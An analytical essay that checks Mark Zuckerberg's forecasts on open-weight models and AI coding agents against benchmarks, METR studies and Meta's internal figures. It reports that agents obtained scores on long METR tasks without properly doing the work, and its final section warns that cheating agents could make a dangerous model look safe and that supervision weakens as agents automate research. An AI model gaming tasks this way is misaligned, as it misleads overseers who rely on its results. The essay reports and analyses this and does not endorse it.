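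Zuckerberg published his essay the same day. He wanted Washington to loosen restrictions on training data and not to restrict distillation. He opposed limits on foreign open models but supported export controls on chips. He blamed the training-data rules for part of the Chinese advantage in open models. Those rules can't be the main cause, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work under them too and have the strongest models. He may have a better case on distillation, if Chinese companies distill closed American models whose terms of use forbid competitors to do so.

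In October Meta released the weights of a version of the model it had withheld. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public, and said it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta encouraged developers to customize the model, and some developers could remove that safety training. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, but not all, can use the model for free. Like Llama, Muse Spark Open is not open source by the strict definition.

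"Most capable US open-weight model" was also a more modest claim than Zuckerberg had hoped to make for Llama 4. There is no sign that Meta has published the weights of its frontier model, Muse Wonder. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot was about to release publicly, ranked above Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's main index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

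### The standing in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on an index that combines many benchmarks. The table shows how far behind five open models were on the day their weights were released.

| Model | Developer | Days behind at release |
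|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon, US | 175 |

By this measure Meta was closer to the frontier with Llama 3.1 than DeepSeek was with R1, so Zuckerberg had good reason to call Llama 3 competitive. American open models have slipped since then. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, while Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, compared with 337 for Kimi and 323 for Ergo. Muse Spark Open presumably ranked below all three.

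Raschka noted that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gaps could be longer. Benchmarks can also hide weaknesses. Mozilla found that open models matched closed ones in some kinds of coding but were well behind in expert professional work and in finding information in very long texts.

Chinese models lead in use by a wider margin than in capability. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic and attracts developers who like to switch between models, so closed models are surely more popular overall. But scientists show a similar preference among open models. In research papers that used a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, according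 to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Alibaba said in August that developers had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, Fortune (2026) reported. Alibaba's figure is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's count of fewer than a billion Qwen downloads from late 2023 to March 2026, so the company was probably counting far more models or including other sites. Even by their lower count, Qwen models had about 154 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice as many as the models of the next eight major developers combined.

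## The forecast of an AI engineer

Zuckerberg expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an AI engineering agent with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer". Such an agent would carry out a software task by itself, whereas an assistant only suggests code to a person. Li said Meta's existing assistant was helping engineers write code more quickly, and that Meta wanted Llama to start making some changes to the company's code.

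Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what Llama 4 and Meta AI might offer in 2025. Zuckerberg said in part of his answer that he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development" that year, but that he expected "a much more dramatic change" in 2026 and beyond. He said Meta would use the agent for its own research and products first, and he didn't know whether it would sell one anytime soon.

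### Three versions of the forecast

Zuckerberg had gone further on Joe Rogan's podcast earlier that month. He said that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", as Nolan reported. He said it would be very expensive to run at first, but that over time AI engineers would write much of the code in Meta's apps "instead of people engineers".

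Zuckerberg made another forecast in April 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going towards these efforts", meaning Meta's work on its internal AI agents. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* extended the forecast in its headline to Meta's code as a whole. The article also accused him of moving the goalposts, saying he had earlier promised agents that could replace most programmers within the year.

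On the call, Zuckerberg said only when it would be possible to build an AI engineering agent. He did not say when Meta would have one, when engineers would use it widely, or when it would replace them. On the podcast he also said Meta would have one in 2025, but he gave no date for replacing people. His April forecast was about how much code AI would write, and it set a higher standard of quality, since he expected the code to be better than that of "the average very good person on the team".

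### How to test for a mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg did not name a test for his forecast, and "mid-level" is a loose job grade. It usually means an engineer with a few years of experience who can finish an assigned task with little help but does not set a project's direction.

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time humans take. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

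| Model | METR's result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the figure for Opus 4.5, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the one for Opus 4.6, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the latest. The later figures are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added longer tasks.

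METR's human testers have about five years of experience on average, so they are a reasonable stand-in for mid-level engineers. But they start each task without knowing the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The tasks are also self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, neither of which is true of much of an engineer's work at Meta.

A 50% success rate is also lower than most employers expect from an engineer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's risk report of May 2026 found that the best public models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1.5 hours. Reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had obtained the score without properly doing the work.

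Benchmarks made from real software projects are closer to an engineer's work. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix reported problems in open-source projects, and the projects' automated tests determine whether it succeeded. The people who maintain such projects rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests, for poor quality or for ignoring the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

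Cognition, which sells a coding agent, tried to fix this with *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), which grades code changes on whether a maintainer would accept them into the project. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Acceptance by a maintainer is the right test of an engineer's work, but the score would be better evidence about Zuckerberg's forecast if it could be compared with a human mid-level engineer's score on the same tasks.

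None of these tests measures whether AI makes a working engineer more productive. METR studied that in a randomized trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had.

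METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. Many developers had declined to do some tasks without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true gain was probably larger.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants typically reported that AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

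### The verdict in 2025 and in 2026

By the end of 2025, the forecast Zuckerberg made on the call was close to right. The best agent could do about half of the tasks that took a skilled newcomer roughly five hours. Even Cal Newport, in his sceptical account of the year, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, called coding agents "impressively adept" at programming tasks with many steps, though he complained that nothing comparable had appeared for other kinds of work. But an agent that failed at half of these five-hour tasks still needed close supervision that a good mid-level engineer doesn't need.

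A year later, the case for the forecast is much stronger. Agents now finish contained tasks that take a person about a week, and the best agents probably exceed the mid-level standard on such work. They are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

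AI agents perform worse in AI companies' internal records than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems, the software that runs trained models.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He calculated that benchmark scores implied an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

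The contrast is probably overstated. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmarks, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. An agent can never reach 80% on a set of tasks if more than a fifth of them are impossible. Still, the 80% figures matter more than the 50% ones to anyone who wants to hand work to an agent without checking it.

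### Coding agents at Meta

Meta did not clearly have an AI engineer of its own in 2025. Goldman (2026) noted in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* that Meta fell behind Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in leading models that year. Zuckerberg later recalled that tools like Anthropic's Claude Code made Meta's executives "super optimistic" about coding agents early in 2026.

The agents seem to have helped. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the beginning of 2025, and that most of the growth came from agentic coding, with a big jump in the last quarter. The heaviest users' output had grown 80% in a year. She did not say how Meta measures output. The heaviest users may also have been unusually productive already, or have had work that suited the tools.

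That same month Meta's leaders planned a much bigger change called Project OT, for "Organization Transformation", according to a Reuters investigation retold in SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026). Under the plan, agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, supervised by teams as small as two or three engineers and a designer. Executives modelled cuts of up to 60% in some teams. In April Meta began recording American employees' keystrokes, clicks and screens to train agents to do office work.

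On May 20, Meta laid off roughly 8,000 people, about 10% of its workforce, and that month it moved about 7,000 others to AI teams. The evening before the layoffs, Zuckerberg had cancelled a second, possibly larger round planned for November.

Zuckerberg had told staff in May that computing and people were the company's two big costs and that more of the money would go to computing, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected*. So Meta was cutting the 8,000 jobs partly to pay for data centers, and partly because it expected agents to take over work they were not yet doing.

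Meta's internal figures suggest why the larger plan was premature. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, lists four changes from a year earlier that Reuters had obtained:

- Changes to the code of internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220%.
- Changes that reached users as new or improved features rose 36%.
- Major technical and security incidents rose 40%.
- The time employees spent fixing those incidents rose 70%.

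Engineers were therefore changing code more than three times as often, while users got about a third more features. The comparison is imperfect because work on internal platforms can take a long time to reach users, and some of it isn't meant to reach them. AI-written code is also not the only possible cause of the incidents. Orosz (2026), in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, blamed the company's leaders for wrecking a successful engineering culture within weeks, and demoralized engineers in the middle of a reorganization may well make more mistakes. But the 36% rise in features is a real gain, similar to the 30% that Li reported.

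At an internal meeting on July 2, 2026, Zuckerberg said that agentic development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a recording described by Paul and Rozen in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. He said the company's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", but he expected more significant benefits within three to six months, or by the start of January 2027 at the latest.

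He was saying that agents had recently improved more slowly than he had expected, and he did not withdraw the forecast he had made on the 2025 call. But he had told Nowak to expect dramatic change from 2026, and the change at Meta was smaller and messier. In August the company was still trying to close its gap with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, according to Levi Li's DigiTimes article *Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race* (2026). In October, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta's engineers had built a new app for Facebook groups by working with AI throughout. This is only one example, chosen by Meta, and adding to a large old system is usually harder than building a new app.

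The April 2025 forecast that AI would write most of the code for Meta's agent work came due at the end of October 2026. Meta does not appear to have published the share of that code written by AI. The forecast would have been right about Anthropic. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

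### Does the first builder get an advantage?

Zuckerberg also said on the call that whichever company built the agent first would have "a meaningful advantage in deploying it to advance their AI research". He did not spell out the mechanism, but the usual argument is a feedback loop:

1. A company builds an agent that can do an engineer's work.
2. It runs many copies of the agent on its own AI research, where they write training code and run experiments.
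3. Its researchers test more ideas each month and find better methods sooner.
4. The company uses those methods to train a better model, which makes a better agent, and goes back to the second step.

A company that starts the loop earlier would pull further ahead with each round if the gains don't shrink and rivals can't get the same agent some other way.

The main doubt about the third step is that writing code is only part of research. Suppose a team spends half its time on code and half on choosing experiments, waiting for them and judging the results. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the speed of the whole is:

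1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times the old speed

Even if coding took no time, the team would be only twice as fast. The half-and-half split is invented, but the limit applies to any task that needs several kinds of work in fixed proportions.

In practice people can change the proportions, for instance by running ten rough experiments instead of a single carefully planned one. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) based an argument on this. Anthropic had said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, whereas a team that kept the proportions fixed in the example above could never produce more than twice as much. Kwa inferred from several standard economic models that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done.

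Kwa assumed that each line of code was worth as much as before, and Meta's figures are a good reason to doubt that. He also noted that others at METR disagreed with him. Anthropic's figures show that an AI can write most of a company's code while leading much less of its research. In August 2026, the month before Claude wrote over 90% of the code, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

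Limited computing power can slow the loop too, because agents and experiments compete for the same chips. More ideas don't help a company that has no spare capacity to test them, and some tests take a long time however good the code is. DeepSeek's pre-training run for V3 took almost two months. Capacity is one area where Meta's heavy capital spending could help it catch up.

People are the other limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) put the output of OpenAI's agents at three days' work for each day a human researcher worked. But people still set the company's priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to scale up. OpenAI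 warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

The best outside evidence on the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America's summary, METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company. If that is right, the advantage is "meaningful". METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

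It is much less clear that the advantage goes to the first builder. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and now has the best public model, which fits Zuckerberg's claim. But OpenAI has strong agents as well, and a company that sells its agent gives part of the advantage to its customers, including Meta. If the leaders were pulling ahead, the open models should have fallen further behind, but by Raschka's measure the best open model in December 2026 was closer to the closed ones than R1 had been at its release. The leaders may have much better unreleased models, and a loop that began in 2026 may not have had time to show. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd thought that Anthropic's quick releases in early 2026 could be the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell.

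### What worries safety researchers

Zuckerberg presented the loop as a prize for the first company to achieve it, but safety researchers worry about the consequences if it works too well. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. Companies and governments would then have much less time to learn what a new model can do and fix any bad behavior before a stronger one replaced it.

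Supervision would also get harder as it became more important. If agents do most of the research, people can check only a small part of it, and METR has already caught agents cheating on long tasks. An agent that cheated in a safety experiment could lead researchers to believe that a dangerous model was safe. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could also work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI. That is a good reason to want them, but someone would still need to check their work. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes for a slowdown.

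The risk can also matter before the companies are close to replacing their researchers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research. One of METR's objections was that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how fast this is happening. For the October assessment, Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Zuckerberg was right about the advantage, the company that holds it will always have the same reason to keep such evidence private.
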